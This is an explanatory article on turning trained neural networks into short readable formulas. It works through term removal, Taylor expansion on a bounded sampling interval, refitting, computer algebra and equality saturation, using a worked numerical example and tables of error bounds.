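# Turning trained neural networks into readable formulas by simplification and Taylor expansion on a bounded interval

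## What does it mean to turn a trained network into a readable formula?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. Training sets these constants so that the function's outputs match a body of data, and the function can then predict outputs for new inputs. Scientists and engineers use networks when they have plenty of measurements but no equation, but they usually cannot read the resulting function. Turning a trained network into a readable formula means shortening the function until a person can understand it, without changing its values much.

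A unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, plus a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. This total is the unit's pre-activation, which Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021) call the synaptic potential in *NN2Poly*. Two common activation functions are the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, and ReLU, which returns the pre-activation when it is positive and zero otherwise.

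### The network is already a formula

A network with one input $x$ and two tanh units, whose outputs enter a final weighted sum, computes

$$f(x) = c + v_1\tanh(w_1x + b_1) + v_2\tanh(w_2x + b_2).$$

It has seven constants. With values picked by hand for illustration, it becomes

$$f(x) = 17.23 - 14.9\tanh(0.3x + 0.66) + 14.9\tanh(0.3x - 0.66).$$

This is a closed-form expression, a formula built from finitely many constants, variables, arithmetic operations and named functions such as sin, exp and log. The hyperbolic tangent qualifies because $\tanh u = 2/(1+e^{-2u}) - 1$. Gorissen's program in *Neural Network Symbolic expression* uses that identity to print a network as one line of text, so that people can run it without the software that produced it. The example in its documentation has two inputs, three hidden units and one output unit. Although this network has only thirteen weights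 and biases, its nested brackets already make the formula hard to read.

Larger networks are formulas in the same sense, but the formulas grow quickly with depth. Each second-layer unit takes the first layer's outputs as its inputs, so writing it out in full requires a copy of every first-layer unit. With three hidden layers of sixteen units each, the full formula for the output repeats each first-layer unit 256 times. In *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, Wetzel (2024) likewise writes that a single unit is a short equation and that the difficulty arises when thousands or millions of them are combined.

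Even the two-unit formula above is hard to read, though every symbol in it is familiar. Few people would guess that it stays within about 0.005 of $x^2$ between $x=-1$ and $x=1$.

### What readers want from a formula

People usually want a formula because they can read it, check it against theory and reuse it elsewhere (Gao, Yi and Sun, 2026, *MorphingNet*). To check it against theory, they need it written in the theory's terms. A physicist who sees $x^2$ may think of kinetic energy or a stretched spring, but a difference of two hyperbolic tangents suggests nothing. Physicists also accept some error to keep a formula short. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) gives the example of $F=ma$, which deliberately leaves out drag and relativity because the extra terms would make the law harder to understand and add very little accuracy.

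A second use is to see which inputs matter. Gao and colleagues trained a network on a million samples with 50 inputs and shortened it to $0.796\,e^{z_2}\sin z_1$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are weighted sums of a few of the inputs. The other inputs had dropped out, which nobody could have seen from the 519 constants in the trained formula.

Readers also want to predict how a formula behaves. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020) reports an online survey, with 334 responses, that tested how well people can do this. Some questions asked for an approximate value, such as that of $(5x_1+1)/\cos(x_2-3.14)$ when $x_1=8$ and $x_2=6.28$, which is about −41. Others asked about general behaviour, such as whether a function stays bounded, or is defined everywhere, while one variable moves through a given interval.

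A transparent model can still be hard to read. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) start from a loan-default model that multiplies 42 features, each raised to its own power. The whole formula is visible, but they still find it cumbersome to inspect. The finance professionals and machine-learning researchers they asked found the model more readable after simplification, although the two groups preferred different forms.

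### Counting length

The simplest measure counts operations and constants. The two-unit network has ten operations (four multiplications, four additions or subtractions, two tanh) and seven constants. Adding the two appearances of $x$ gives 19 symbols, which are the nodes of the expression tree, a diagram in which each operation branches to its inputs. By the same count, $x^2$ has three nodes. *Scalable Neural Symbolic Regression using Control Variables* (2023) uses a shortcut that doubles the number of two-argument operations and adds the number of one-argument functions. This always gives one less than the number of nodes. For the two-unit network, it gives $2\times 8+2=18$.

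Node counts illustrate the problem with ordinary networks. For a task that uses 85 animal attributes to choose among 50 species, *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) reports 1,105,100 nodes for a model built from ordinary networks. A purely linear model was about as accurate but still had 12,847 nodes.

Complexity counts from different papers may not be comparable. SRBench, a standard benchmark for methods that find formulas, lets each method supply its own measure of complexity. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) treats those figures as incomparable and counts nodes after automatic simplification instead. Gao and colleagues count "unit operations" and constants rather than nodes. Before shortening, the 50-input formula had 48 unit operations and 519 constants.

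Length is also only a stand-in for difficulty. From their survey answers Virgolin and colleagues fitted a readability score, in per cent, that combines correctness with the respondent's confidence:

$$79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_{nao} - 4.5\,n_{naoc}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of nodes, $n_o$ the number of operations, $n_{nao}$ the number of non-arithmetic operations such as sine, and $n_{naoc}$ the number of times one such operation acts directly on another. Adding "+ 3" to a formula lowers the score by 0.9 points. Wrapping part of it in a sine lowers the score by 4.1, or by 8.6 if the sine sits directly inside another non-arithmetic function. The weights are rough, because the score accounted for about half the variation in 73 groups of answers and the survey formulas contained no tanh. Still, the result suggests that a slightly longer polynomial can be easier to read than a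 shorter formula with nested functions. Readability also depends on what the variables stand for. *SymbolNet* (2024) gives a formula for recognising a handwritten zero that uses one sine, some sums and a product, with a complexity of 129. Its variables are dozens of individual pixels, and there is no theory of pixels to check the formula against.

Length also makes networks harder for language models to read. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, gave the language model GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of tanh networks trained on simulated patients, without a calculating tool. With 353 weights, it found the relationship planted in the data in all 12 runs. With 3,457 weights, it found a planted interaction between two laboratory values in one of three runs. When given a calculating tool, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and did as well when the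 tool gave it only the network's predictions. So length is an obstacle to reading a formula, but not to finding out what the network computes if one can evaluate the formula freely.

### Why the inputs need a range

The two-unit network is nearly $x^2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, but not for all $x$. At $x=3$ it gives about 7.1 instead of 9, and at $x=10$ it gives about 17 instead of 100. The approximation works between −1 and 1 because each unit's pre-activation stays on a short arc of the tanh curve. The first unit's runs only from 0.36 to 0.96, and the second unit's covers the mirror image of that arc. On these arcs, the difference of the two curves bends almost exactly like a parabola. Far outside them, tanh is flat, so the network's output is too.

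The sampling interval is the range of input values from which the training data came. With several inputs, it is the box formed by their ranges. Whether a term is "small" or an approximation is "close" depends on this interval. The term $0.01x^3$ is never larger than 0.01 on $[-1,1]$, but it reaches 10 on $[-10,10]$. Many methods rescale the inputs first to make such comparisons easy. Gao and colleagues map every input to $[-1,1]$ by subtracting the midpoint of its declared range and dividing by half the width.

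Two measures of closeness recur. For a function $f$ and its replacement $g$ on an interval $[a,b]$, the worst-case error is the largest gap anywhere,

$$E_{\max} = \max_{a\le x\le b}|f(x)-g(x)|,$$

and the root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared gap,

$$E_{\mathrm{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b \big(f(x)-g(x)\big)^2\,dx}.$$

On a data set, an average over the data points replaces the integral. For the two-unit network and $x^2$ on $[-1,1]$, the values are about 0.005 and 0.003. The root-mean-square error never exceeds the worst-case error but can be far smaller. A replacement that is off by 0.5 on one hundredth of the interval and exact elsewhere has a root-mean-square error of 0.05.

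The tolerance is the largest error that a simplification may cause on the sampling interval, and it matters whether it limits the root-mean-square error or the worst-case error. Gao and colleagues limit the root-mean-square error on held-out data, so their check could miss a narrow spike between data points. Lumadjeng and colleagues derive a worst-case limit. They scale every feature to a fixed positive range, so the sizes of the deleted exponents alone limit how much the logarithm of the model's score can change for any input in that range.

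The interval matters just as much when a series replaces an activation function. The series is accurate near its expansion point, and the input range and weights together determine how far the pre-activations stray from that point. In one network in *Towards a mathematical framework to inform Neural Network modelling via Polynomial Regression* (2021), the pre-activations stayed where the series was accurate, and the resulting polynomial worked. In another, many of them fell outside that region, and the series diverged from the true function. Retraining on the same data can produce different weights and a different outcome. The unsuccessful replies that Liu and Yang collected also extended a local approximation too far. GPT-6 Astra could not evaluate the larger networks across the whole range, so it computed the slope at a midpoint and extended it in a straight line. The slope was correct,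 but the line was a poor description of the network as a whole.

### Two kinds of network

Activation functions such as tanh and ReLU are popular because they train well, and they seldom appear in the laws a reader hopes to find. Other networks use units that are elementary functions from the start. The equation learner, or EQL, is an early example, a shallow network with mathematical operators as activation functions, in the description by Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*. Montazerin, Ortega and Srivastava (2026), in *SMILE*, put five units in each layer: sine, multiplication, identity, logarithm and exponential. Their multiplication unit computes

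$$\prod_j z_j^{\,w_j} = \exp\Big(\sum_j w_j\log z_j\Big),$$

so that its weights are exponents. With weights 1 and −1 it divides one input by another, and a single weight of ½ makes it a square root. After pruning, the removal of weights and units that contribute little, such a network can be readable as it stands.

The two kinds are less distinct than they look. Montazerin and colleagues prove that their units can reproduce any network of sigmoid units (the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-u})$, is tanh shifted and rescaled), so an elementary network can be as opaque as an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues, whose units change shape during training, found that a unit unable to express a sine exactly learned a ratio of polynomials close to it. They call their trained formulas "accurate but long". Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which train a flexible curve on every connection, also need a later step to match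 the curves to named functions.

### Rewriting or searching

There are two ways to turn a trained network into a short formula. The first is to rewrite the network's own formula, as Morala and colleagues do when they compute the coefficients of a polynomial directly from the network's weights. The second is to ignore the weights and search for a new formula that gives the same outputs. This is a case of symbolic regression, which searches for a closed-form expression that fits data and determines both its structure and its constants. When the data are the recorded inputs and outputs of a network or one of its parts, this is called symbolic distillation, the method of Tan and colleagues.

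Rewriting starts from an expression that is already accurate, so one can measure how much accuracy each change loses and undo it. A search has no such starting point, but it is not tied to the network's roundabout way of computing something simple. Wetzel also objects to imitation because a formula that replicates a network's output need not rely on the same features as the network. Rewriting is less exposed to this problem but not immune, because each approximation and each adjustment of constants moves the formula away from the network's weights. A faithful rewriting also does not guarantee recovery, which means arriving at the formula that generated the data, up to algebraic rearrangement, because it reproduces any errors the network makes.

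The rewriting route has four steps.

1. Remove: delete the negligible terms, those whose absence changes the output on the sampling interval by less than the tolerance.
2. Expand: where a unit's pre-activation stays within a narrow enough range, replace the unit by the first few terms of a series, which turns it into a polynomial.
3. Recognise: compare the resulting polynomials and series with a function library, a list of named functions such as sine and exp, and substitute a named function where one matches.
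4. Refit: adjust the constants that remain so that the shorter formula fits the data again.

Published methods vary this scheme. Montazerin and colleagues do not need Taylor expansion, because their network's units already compute named functions, and they finish by rounding the constants. Gao and colleagues apply their rewrites in rounds, refitting as they go, until no further change passes the error check.

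## How does the procedure run on a small example?

A constructed example shows all four steps at a size that a calculator can check. Its constants are hand-picked rather than trained. Suppose that a network with a cosine unit, a tanh unit and a sine unit has learned the following formula from data on the sampling interval $[-1,1]$:

$$F(x) = 50 - 50\cos(0.1x) + 1.2\tanh(0.2x) + 0.002\sin(9x).$$

The worst-case error must stay within a tolerance of 0.01. On this interval, $F$ ranges from about −0.06 to 0.49, so the tolerance is roughly 2 per cent of the output's range. As an expression tree, $F$ has 22 nodes.

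### Removing the ripple

The last term, $0.002\sin(9x)$, never exceeds 0.002 in size because a sine stays between −1 and 1. Deleting it uses a fifth of the tolerance and leaves 0.008 for everything else.

The decision to drop a term here depends on its effect on the output, not the size of its weight. Martius and Lampert (2016), who introduced the equation learner in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, set every weight smaller than 0.001 to zero near the end of training and then trained the others further. That rule would keep the ripple, whose weight is 0.002, even though a tolerance of 0.01 allows it to be dropped.

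### Two huge terms that nearly cancel

The first two terms, 50 and $-50\cos(0.1x)$, have to be judged together because they nearly cancel. The cosine term runs from −50 at the centre of the interval to −49.75 at the ends, so their sum is never larger than 0.25. Judged separately, each would look far more important, because deleting it alone would change the output by about 50, or 5,000 times the tolerance.

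Writing out the cosine's series makes the cancellation visible. For small $u$, $\cos u = 1 - u^2/2 + u^4/24 - \dots$, and with $u = 0.1x$ the constant 50 removes the leading 1:

$$50 - 50\cos(0.1x) = 50\left(\frac{(0.1x)^2}{2} - \frac{(0.1x)^4}{24} + \dots\right) = 0.25x^2 - 0.00021x^4 + \dots$$

Treating the two terms separately can cause several mistakes. Replacing $\cos(0.1x)$ by 1 removes the whole quadratic term. The two differ by at most 0.005 on this interval, which is within the tolerance, but the output weight multiplies that error by 50. Rounding is just as risky, because a change of 0.1 per cent in one of the two 50s shifts the output by 0.05, five times the tolerance.

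A large pair can also make other terms look small. One rule in Gao and colleagues' pruning stage deletes any coefficient below a set fraction of the largest coefficient feeding the same sum. With a fraction of 0.05 and a largest coefficient of 50, the cut-off would be 2.5, and the rule would delete $1.2\tanh(0.2x)$, which contributes up to 0.24 to the output. Their own network is less likely to lose such terms, because one of its units can produce $(1-\cos\omega z)/\omega$ as a single quantity. With $\omega = 0.1$ and an outgoing weight of 5, this unit gives exactly the example's pair. The cut-off then falls to 0.25, so the tanh term survives. They also try several fractions, including zero, and refit after each.

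### Why a network might contain such a pair

The pair is artificial, but Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, show how the same mechanism lets four smooth units multiply two inputs. Each unit receives a sum or difference of the inputs, and the four outputs combine so that the constant and linear parts of their series cancel, leaving the product plus a small error. Multiplying the input weights by a small factor $\lambda$ reduces the error, and multiplying the output weights by $1/\lambda^2$ restores the scale. They note that $1/\lambda$ of about 10 already works reasonably well.

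The constructed pair follows the same pattern with $\lambda = 0.1$, so the input weight is 0.1 and the output weight is $0.5 \times 100 = 50$. A network with a cosine unit but no squaring unit could build $0.25x^2$ this way.

Higher powers need larger weights. De Ryck, Lanthaler and Mishra (2021), in *On the approximation of functions by tanh neural networks*, build odd powers of $x$ from differences of tanh units. With a step size of 0.1, their construction for the cube reduces to

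$$x^3 \approx 3000\tanh(0.05x) - 1000\tanh(0.15x).$$

At $x=1$ the two terms are 149.88 and −148.89, which add up to 0.99. The worst-case error on $[-1,1]$ is just under 0.01. Reducing that error a hundredfold requires a step size ten times smaller, which makes the output weights a thousand times larger.

The remainder need not be a power of $x$ at all. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, consider the sum

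$$\frac{1}{h}\tanh\big((1+h)x\big) - \frac{1}{h}\tanh(x).$$

As $h$ shrinks, the weights grow without limit, but the sum approaches $x$ times the slope of tanh at $x$. With $h=0.01$, each term reaches about 76 on $[-1,1]$, but their sum never exceeds about 0.45. A single unit can also cancel against the network's constant, as in the example. Bioli and colleagues show that $e^{2b}(\tanh(x+b)-1)$ approaches $-2e^{-2x}$ as $b$ grows.

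These constructions prove that such weights can represent simple functions, but not that training will find them. Lin and colleagues point out that practical training cannot reach arbitrarily large weights. But Gao and colleagues found redundant branches that cancelled one another in their trained networks, so a simplification procedure has to handle them.

### Expanding what is left

With the ripple gone and the pair rewritten, only the tanh unit remains. Its pre-activation, $0.2x$, stays between −0.2 and 0.2, where the curve is almost straight. The series $\tanh u = u - u^3/3 + \dots$ gives

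$$1.2\tanh(0.2x) = 0.24x - 0.0032x^3 + \dots$$

Keeping the first term of each series leaves

$$g(x) = 0.25x^2 + 0.24x,$$

which has 9 nodes instead of 22. Each change has its own largest error on the interval, and the total cannot exceed their sum:

| Change | Largest error on $[-1,1]$ |
|---|---|
| Delete $0.002\sin(9x)$ | 0.00200 |
| Replace $50-50\cos(0.1x)$ by $0.25x^2$ | 0.00021 |
| Replace $1.2\tanh(0.2x)$ by $0.24x$ | 0.00315 |
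| Sum | 0.00536 |

The errors add up to at most about 0.0054, a little over half the tolerance. The actual worst-case error is smaller, about 0.0025 at $x=1$, because the ripple partly offsets the missing cubic term there.

Errors can add up across changes, so if each of three changes could use the full tolerance, the final formula might be wrong by 0.03. Gao and colleagues avoid this by holding every later version to a single error limit, measured from the original formula. For the series steps, the general remainder bound replaces the direct calculation used here.

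The recognition step adds little here, since a quadratic is already readable. It can still rule out an alternative, because two matching coefficients are not enough to identify a function. For example, an exponential of the form $c(e^{kx}-1)$ matches both coefficients when $k\approx2.08$ and $c\approx0.115$. But its series also has a cubic term of about $0.17x^3$, where $F$ has almost none, and at $x=1$ it gives 0.81 instead of 0.49.

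### Refitting the two constants

The coefficients 0.25 and 0.24 describe the curve near $x=0$, where the series begin. Refitting chooses the coefficients that work best over the whole interval. Least squares with equal weight everywhere means choosing $a$ and $b$ in $ax^2+bx$ to minimise

$$\int_{-1}^{1}\big(F(x)-ax^2-bx\big)^2\,dx.$$

On an interval centred on zero the two coefficients do not affect each other, because $x\cdot x^2 = x^3$ integrates to zero. This special case of the general refitting formula gives

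$$a = \frac{5}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}x^2F(x)\,dx \approx 0.2499, \qquad b = \frac{3}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}xF(x)\,dx \approx 0.2387.$$

The quadratic coefficient barely changes. The linear coefficient falls from 0.24 to about 0.239 because it partly compensates for what the earlier steps dropped. The best least-squares linear approximation to $x^3$ on this interval is $0.6x$, so the missing $-0.0032x^3$ lowers the linear coefficient by 0.0019. The ripple raises it by 0.0006 because its waves don't quite average out.

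The root-mean-square error falls modestly, from 0.00146 to 0.00127, as does the worst-case error, from 0.0025 to 0.0022. Most of the remaining error is the ripple, which no choice of $a$ and $b$ can reproduce. With rounded constants, the result is $0.25x^2+0.239x$.

### The same formula on other intervals

Whether the procedure returns a quadratic depends on the interval and the tolerance as well as on $F$. On the narrower interval $[-0.2,0.2]$, the term $0.25x^2$ is at most $0.25\times0.04=0.01$, which equals the tolerance. Deleting both this term and the ripple would raise the possible error to just over 0.012, so the term must be kept. With a tolerance of 0.0125, both can be deleted, which leaves the straight line $0.24x$.

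Whether the line passes also depends on whether it is checked before or after refitting. Gao and colleagues first check each replacement as proposed; if no candidate passes, they refit the first few and check those again. The straight line would pass this second check even at the original tolerance if the refit may add a constant, because the least-squares line, $0.2527x+0.0033$, stays within 0.0073 of $F$ on $[-0.2,0.2]$.

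The fitted line misses the origin, although $F(0)=0$, and its slope is 0.253 instead of 0.24. The slope is steeper because the sine term completes little more than a quarter of a cycle on each side of zero over this short interval. The fit therefore treats part of the sine as a linear trend, which changes the line's constants even though the sine term is small enough to delete.

Widening the interval to $[-10,10]$ has the opposite effect. The ripple is still negligible, but the cosine's pre-activation now reaches 1. Matching the pair to within 0.01 takes three terms:

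$$0.25x^2 - 0.000208333x^4 + 0.0000000694x^6.$$

The original $50-50\cos(0.1x)$ is easier to read, so it stays. Martius and Lampert also prefer $\cos x$ to its truncated series $1-x^2/2+x^4/24$ because it is simpler. The tanh unit has to stay too, since its pre-activation reaches 2, where its series about zero no longer converges. On this interval, the procedure removes only the ripple.

### What happens at x = 10

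Now suppose someone uses the formulas at $x=10$, though the data still come only from $[-1,1]$. The original gives about 24.1, and the short formula gives $25+2.4=27.4$. Refitting the short formula barely helps, lowering its result to 27.37. Replacing the cosine pair with a parabola causes about 2.0 of the 3.3 gap, and replacing tanh with a straight line causes about 1.2.

The original's behaviour at $x=10$ follows from the units that the network happened to have, so coming first and being longer are not reasons to trust it. The short formula is right if the data came from $0.25x^2+0.24x$, in which case the network may have imitated a parabola with a cosine, but wrong if they came from a slow oscillation.

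The data don't show whether the cosine pair or the parabola is right, because the two never differ by more than about 0.0002 between −1 and 1. The noise that Martius and Lampert add to their pendulum training data has a standard deviation of 0.01, fifty times that difference. Even 10,000 measurements with that much noise would not reliably distinguish the two formulas.

Measurements from outside the interval can separate them easily. In *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*, Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018) usually trained on inputs between −1 and 1, then chose among more than a hundred candidate formulas. About 40 points from outside the training range were enough to identify the right one, because right and wrong formulas differed so much there. In the constructed example, one measurement at $x=10$ with an error well below 3 would be enough to choose between 24.1 and 27.4.

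## Which terms can be removed from the formula?

In the small example, a calculator was enough to judge each term. A longer formula needs a more systematic approach, starting with exact algebra. This shortens the formula without changing its values, so it uses none of the tolerance. It also combines terms that are large individually but nearly cancel.

### Exact algebra

Collecting like terms turns $3x+2x$ into $5x$. Constant folding replaces any part without variables with its value. For example, if all of a tanh unit's input weights are zero, its contribution $v\tanh(b)$ is a number that can be added to the network's other constant. Nested factors such as $a(bx)$ merge into one constant times $x$. Two tanh units with the same input weights and bias merge into one whose output weight is the sum of theirs.

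*Grow and mow*, a blog post of April 2026 about building formulas from many small corrections, has an example that needs several of these steps:

$$1.18\,y(x+y) - 0.18\,y(x+y) - 0.42y - 1.01(y-0.51)^2 - 0.76.$$

Multiplying out and collecting like terms gives $xy - 0.01y^2 + 0.61y - 1.02$, to two decimals. (The post gives the coefficient of $y$ as 0.77, which is an arithmetic error.) The original formula contributes three $y^2$ terms, two of them with coefficients larger than 1 in absolute value, but they add up to only $-0.01y^2$. Expansion can also make a formula longer, because multiplying two sums of 15 terms can produce 225 terms. The post's program therefore abandons the expansion if the result has more than 200 terms.

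Identities between named functions go further. The two-unit network that imitates $x^2$ contains a difference of two hyperbolic tangents with the same input weight, and such a difference has an exact shorter form:

$$\tanh A-\tanh B = \frac{2\sinh(A-B)}{\cosh(A+B)+\cosh(A-B)}.$$

With $A = 0.3x+0.66$ and $B = 0.3x-0.66$, the network becomes

$$f(x) = 17.23 - \frac{51.797}{\cosh(0.6x)+2.0053},$$

apart from the rounding of two constants. This has 10 nodes instead of 19, but it still gives no hint of a parabola. Exact algebra can't produce $x^2$ here, because the network is not exactly $x^2$.

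Some identities hold only for certain inputs, so whether they apply depends on the sampling interval. The ReLU unit $\max(0.3x+0.66,\,0)$ equals $0.3x+0.66$ on $[-1,1]$ because its pre-activation is at least 0.36 there. *EGG-SR*, a method that builds such identities into the search for formulas, treats $\log(x_1^2x_2^3)$ and $2\log x_1+3\log x_2$ as the same function. This exchange is safe only if the sampling interval keeps both inputs positive, because only the first expression is defined when $x_1$ is negative and $x_2$ is positive.

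Merging constants also makes later refitting easier. In $\theta_1x/\theta_2$, doubling both constants leaves the value unchanged, so the data cannot determine them separately. Kronberger and Olivetti de França (2025) point out in *Effects of reducing redundant parameters in parameter optimization for symbolic regression* that redundant constants make the least-squares problem badly conditioned, so tiny changes in the data can move the fitted constants a long way.

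### What computer algebra systems miss

Computer algebra systems such as Maple, Mathematica and the free Python library SymPy apply these rules automatically and quickly, but they don't always find the shortest form. In *Can the Eureqa symbolic regression program, computer algebra and numerical analysis help each other?*, Stoutemyer (2012) compared two of them with Eureqa, a program that searches for formulas by mutating and recombining candidates. His test formula was a sum of seven products of sines and cosines.

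| Program | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Maple | $4\sin x\cos^5x\,(2\cos^2x-1)$ | 0.03 seconds |
| Mathematica | $2(\sin 3x-\sin x)\cos^5x$ | 0.08 seconds |
| Eureqa | $\cos^4x\,\sin 4x$ | 3 seconds to several minutes |

All three results are equal to the original. Eureqa was given only a table of the formula's values between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, so at first its answer was known only to be a very close fit, with a largest error of about $4\times10^{-10}$. Stoutemyer then used Mathematica to subtract it from the original and got exactly zero, which showed that the two are equal. Combining a numerical guess with an algebraic proof in this way is still useful.

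Another of his examples matters for ReLU networks. He could not get Maple or Mathematica to reduce

$$\max(x-y,\,0)-\max(y-x,\,0)$$

to $x-y$, although Eureqa found this quickly. These are two ReLU units with opposite pre-activations, and together they form a straight line. A system without that rule would leave both in the formula. But Stoutemyer made most of his examples by disguising short formulas, and he had trouble finding any that defeated both systems. He recommends Eureqa as an occasional supplement to computer algebra.

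In *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression Using a Computer Algebra System*, Fox, Tran and colleagues (2023) needed to recognise known laws among thousands of generated formulas for how gases stick to surfaces. They found that SymPy did not reliably simplify formulas of even modest size when every constant was a symbol, so they replaced the constants with either their fitted values or distinct prime numbers. Distinct primes have no common factor, which makes accidental cancellations less likely.

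Even then, SymPy's standard command missed some reductions. Fox and colleagues added a step that divides the top and bottom of a fraction by a leading coefficient:

$$\frac{c_1x}{c_2x^2+c_3x+c_4}\;\to\;\frac{c_1'x}{x^2+c_2'x+c_3'}.$$

This removes one constant out of four and changes no values. In *Benchmarking symbolic regression constant optimization schemes*, dos Reis, Caminha and Penna (2024) also consider a single call to SymPy's command too weak for comparing formulas. They call it on the whole formula, clean up the numbers to 15 digits, and then simplify every subexpression again, starting with the innermost.

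### Keeping every equivalent form

One reason for these misses is that ordinary simplification overwrites the formula at each step, so the order of the steps matters. Olivetti de França and Kronberger (2023), in *Reducing Overparameterization of Symbolic Regression Models with Equality Saturation*, illustrate this with

$$\frac{a(bx+cy)}{d},$$

where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are constants. Suppose the program multiplies out first and merges $ab$ and $ac$. It gets $(a'x+b'y)/d$, and with their small set of rules it is then stuck with three constants. If it first merges $a$ and $d$ and then multiplies out, it gets $a'x+b'y$, with only two.

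Equality saturation avoids choosing an order for the rules. It stores the formula in an equality graph, or e-graph, which groups equal subexpressions into classes. Applying a rule adds the new form to the right class and deletes nothing. For $(1\cdot x)+x$, the rule $1\cdot a\to a$ puts $1\cdot x$ and $x$ in the same class. The rule $a+a\to2a$ then applies and adds $2x$ to the class of the whole expression. Because the forms share subexpressions, a small graph can hold a huge number of them.

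The program repeats this until no rule adds anything new, a state called saturation. It can then extract the form with the fewest nodes, or the fewest constants if the next step is refitting. In one example, the symbolic regression program Operon produced a formula with ten constants. SymPy reduced them to four, but three are enough. Olivetti de França and Kronberger tested equality saturation on formulas from six programs. It usually reached the smallest possible number of constants, and its results were better and more consistent than SymPy's.

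The graph may grow too large to saturate, so programs limit time and memory. *Grow and mow* leaves the distributive law, $a(b+c)=ab+ac$, out of its e-graph for this reason and multiplies out polynomials separately. Some rules hold only under certain conditions, and the graph can store the facts needed to check them. In Olivetti de Franca and Kronberger (2025), *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression*, each class can store facts such as whether its value is always positive. A program can then check that $a$ and $b$ are positive before it replaces $\log(ab)$ by $\log a+\log b$.

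### Why no program can always recognise equal formulas

Two formulas that end up in the same class are equal, but formulas in different classes may also be equal if there were too few rules to prove it. Adding rules helps, but no set of rules can settle every case.

In 1968, Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide, for every formula in a certain class, whether it is zero for all real $x$. The class consists of formulas built from $x$, the rational numbers, $\pi$, $\ln2$, the exponential function, sine and the absolute value by addition, subtraction, multiplication and substitution. Since $f=g$ exactly when $f-g$ is zero everywhere, no algorithm can decide whether two such formulas are equal either. Later proofs showed that the result holds even without the exponential function and $\ln2$.

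Richardson's theorem applies only to certain classes of formulas. We can check whether two polynomials with rational coefficients are equal by multiplying them out and comparing coefficients. Fox and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply to their own formulas, which use only the four arithmetic operations. Even within Richardson's class, many individual equalities are easy to prove.

The proof uses the zeros of $\sin(\pi x)$ to pick out the whole numbers, so it needs the entire real line. Simplifying within a tolerance on a bounded interval only requires knowing that $f$ and $g$ stay close there, which a grid of test points can usually establish. If the slope of $f-g$ never exceeds $M$ in size and the points are a distance $h$ apart, the largest error on the interval is at most $Mh/2$ above the largest error at the grid points. With $M=2$ and $h=0.001$, $Mh/2$ is 0.001.

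### Measuring a term's contribution

Once exact algebra can't shorten the formula any more, further shortening changes its values. Deleting a term $t(x)$ from the outermost sum changes the output by exactly $t(x)$. The resulting error is therefore the term's largest absolute value on the interval if the tolerance limits maximum error, or its root-mean-square value if the tolerance limits root-mean-square error.

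As in the small example, the size of a coefficient is a poor guide to a term's contribution, which also depends on the interval. On $[0,\,0.5]$, $5x^{10}$ never exceeds 0.005. Coefficients also depend on units. Changing a length from metres to millimetres divides the coefficient of a linear term by 1,000 but leaves the term's contribution unchanged. In *Rounding coefficients and artificially underflowing terms in non-numeric expressions*, Corless, Postma and Stoutemyer (2011) develop criteria, unaffected by such scaling, for deleting terms and rounding coefficients. Stoutemyer applies the same idea to digits in his Eureqa study. If a term contributes at most 1 per cent, its coefficient can have two fewer digits than the coefficient of the largest term.

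Some terms are large but hardly vary, so a constant can replace them. On $[-1,1]$, $3\cos(0.01x)$ stays close to 3 and changes by only 0.00015. Deleting it would cause an error of about 3. The constant halfway between the term's largest and smallest values minimizes the worst-case error, which is then half the variation.

With several inputs, a term's maximum over the whole box can be larger than its maximum over the data. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ both range from 0 to 10, but always add up to 10 in the data. The term $0.5x_1x_2$ reaches 50 at a corner of the box but only 12.5 on the data. Using the maximum over the box is safer, though it may keep terms that matter only for input combinations that never occur.

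### How errors add and grow

The worst-case error from deleting several terms is at most the sum of their individual worst-case contributions. The root-mean-square error often grows more slowly. If the deleted terms are uncorrelated over the interval, their squared contributions add, so deleting ten terms that each contribute a root-mean-square error of 0.003 causes a total of about 0.0095 instead of 0.03.

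Terms inside another function need one more step. If $g$ is the outer function and its slope never exceeds $L$ in size over the values that can reach it, then

$$|g(u+\delta)-g(u)|\le L\,|\delta|.$$

If the outer function's slope never exceeds $L$ in absolute value, an inner error of $\delta$ becomes an outer error of at most $L|\delta|$. The slopes of tanh, sine and ReLU never exceed 1, so these functions do not enlarge an error. An exponential can enlarge one. If its argument goes up to 3, its slope reaches about 20, and deleting an inner term of 0.001 can change the result by about 0.02. Square roots and logarithms are risky near zero, where their slopes grow without bound.

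A flat stretch has the opposite effect. If a tanh unit's pre-activation stays between 2 and 3, changing it by up to 0.1 changes the output by less than 0.009, so even a fairly large inner term may be negligible.

Output weights multiply the error again. If the outer function has steepest slope $L$ and output weight $v$, an output tolerance of $\tau$ allows an inner error of up to $\tau/(|v|L)$. With $\tau=0.01$, $v=50$ and $L=1$, that is 0.0002. In a deeper network, the weights and slopes multiply along each path from the deleted term to the output, and these products add up across paths. This bound is often pessimistic because it assumes that every function is at its steepest at once and that no errors offset each other. It is useful for finding candidates for removal, but the final check should compare the complete formulas.

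### One by one or in groups

The simplest way to use contributions is to measure each term once and delete all those below a threshold. *Grow and mow* deletes each term whose largest value on the training data is under 3 per cent of the largest term's. This takes one measurement per term, but it does not limit the total error from the deletions. If ten terms each reach 2.9 per cent, the method deletes all ten, and the error can reach 29 per cent of the largest term's maximum.

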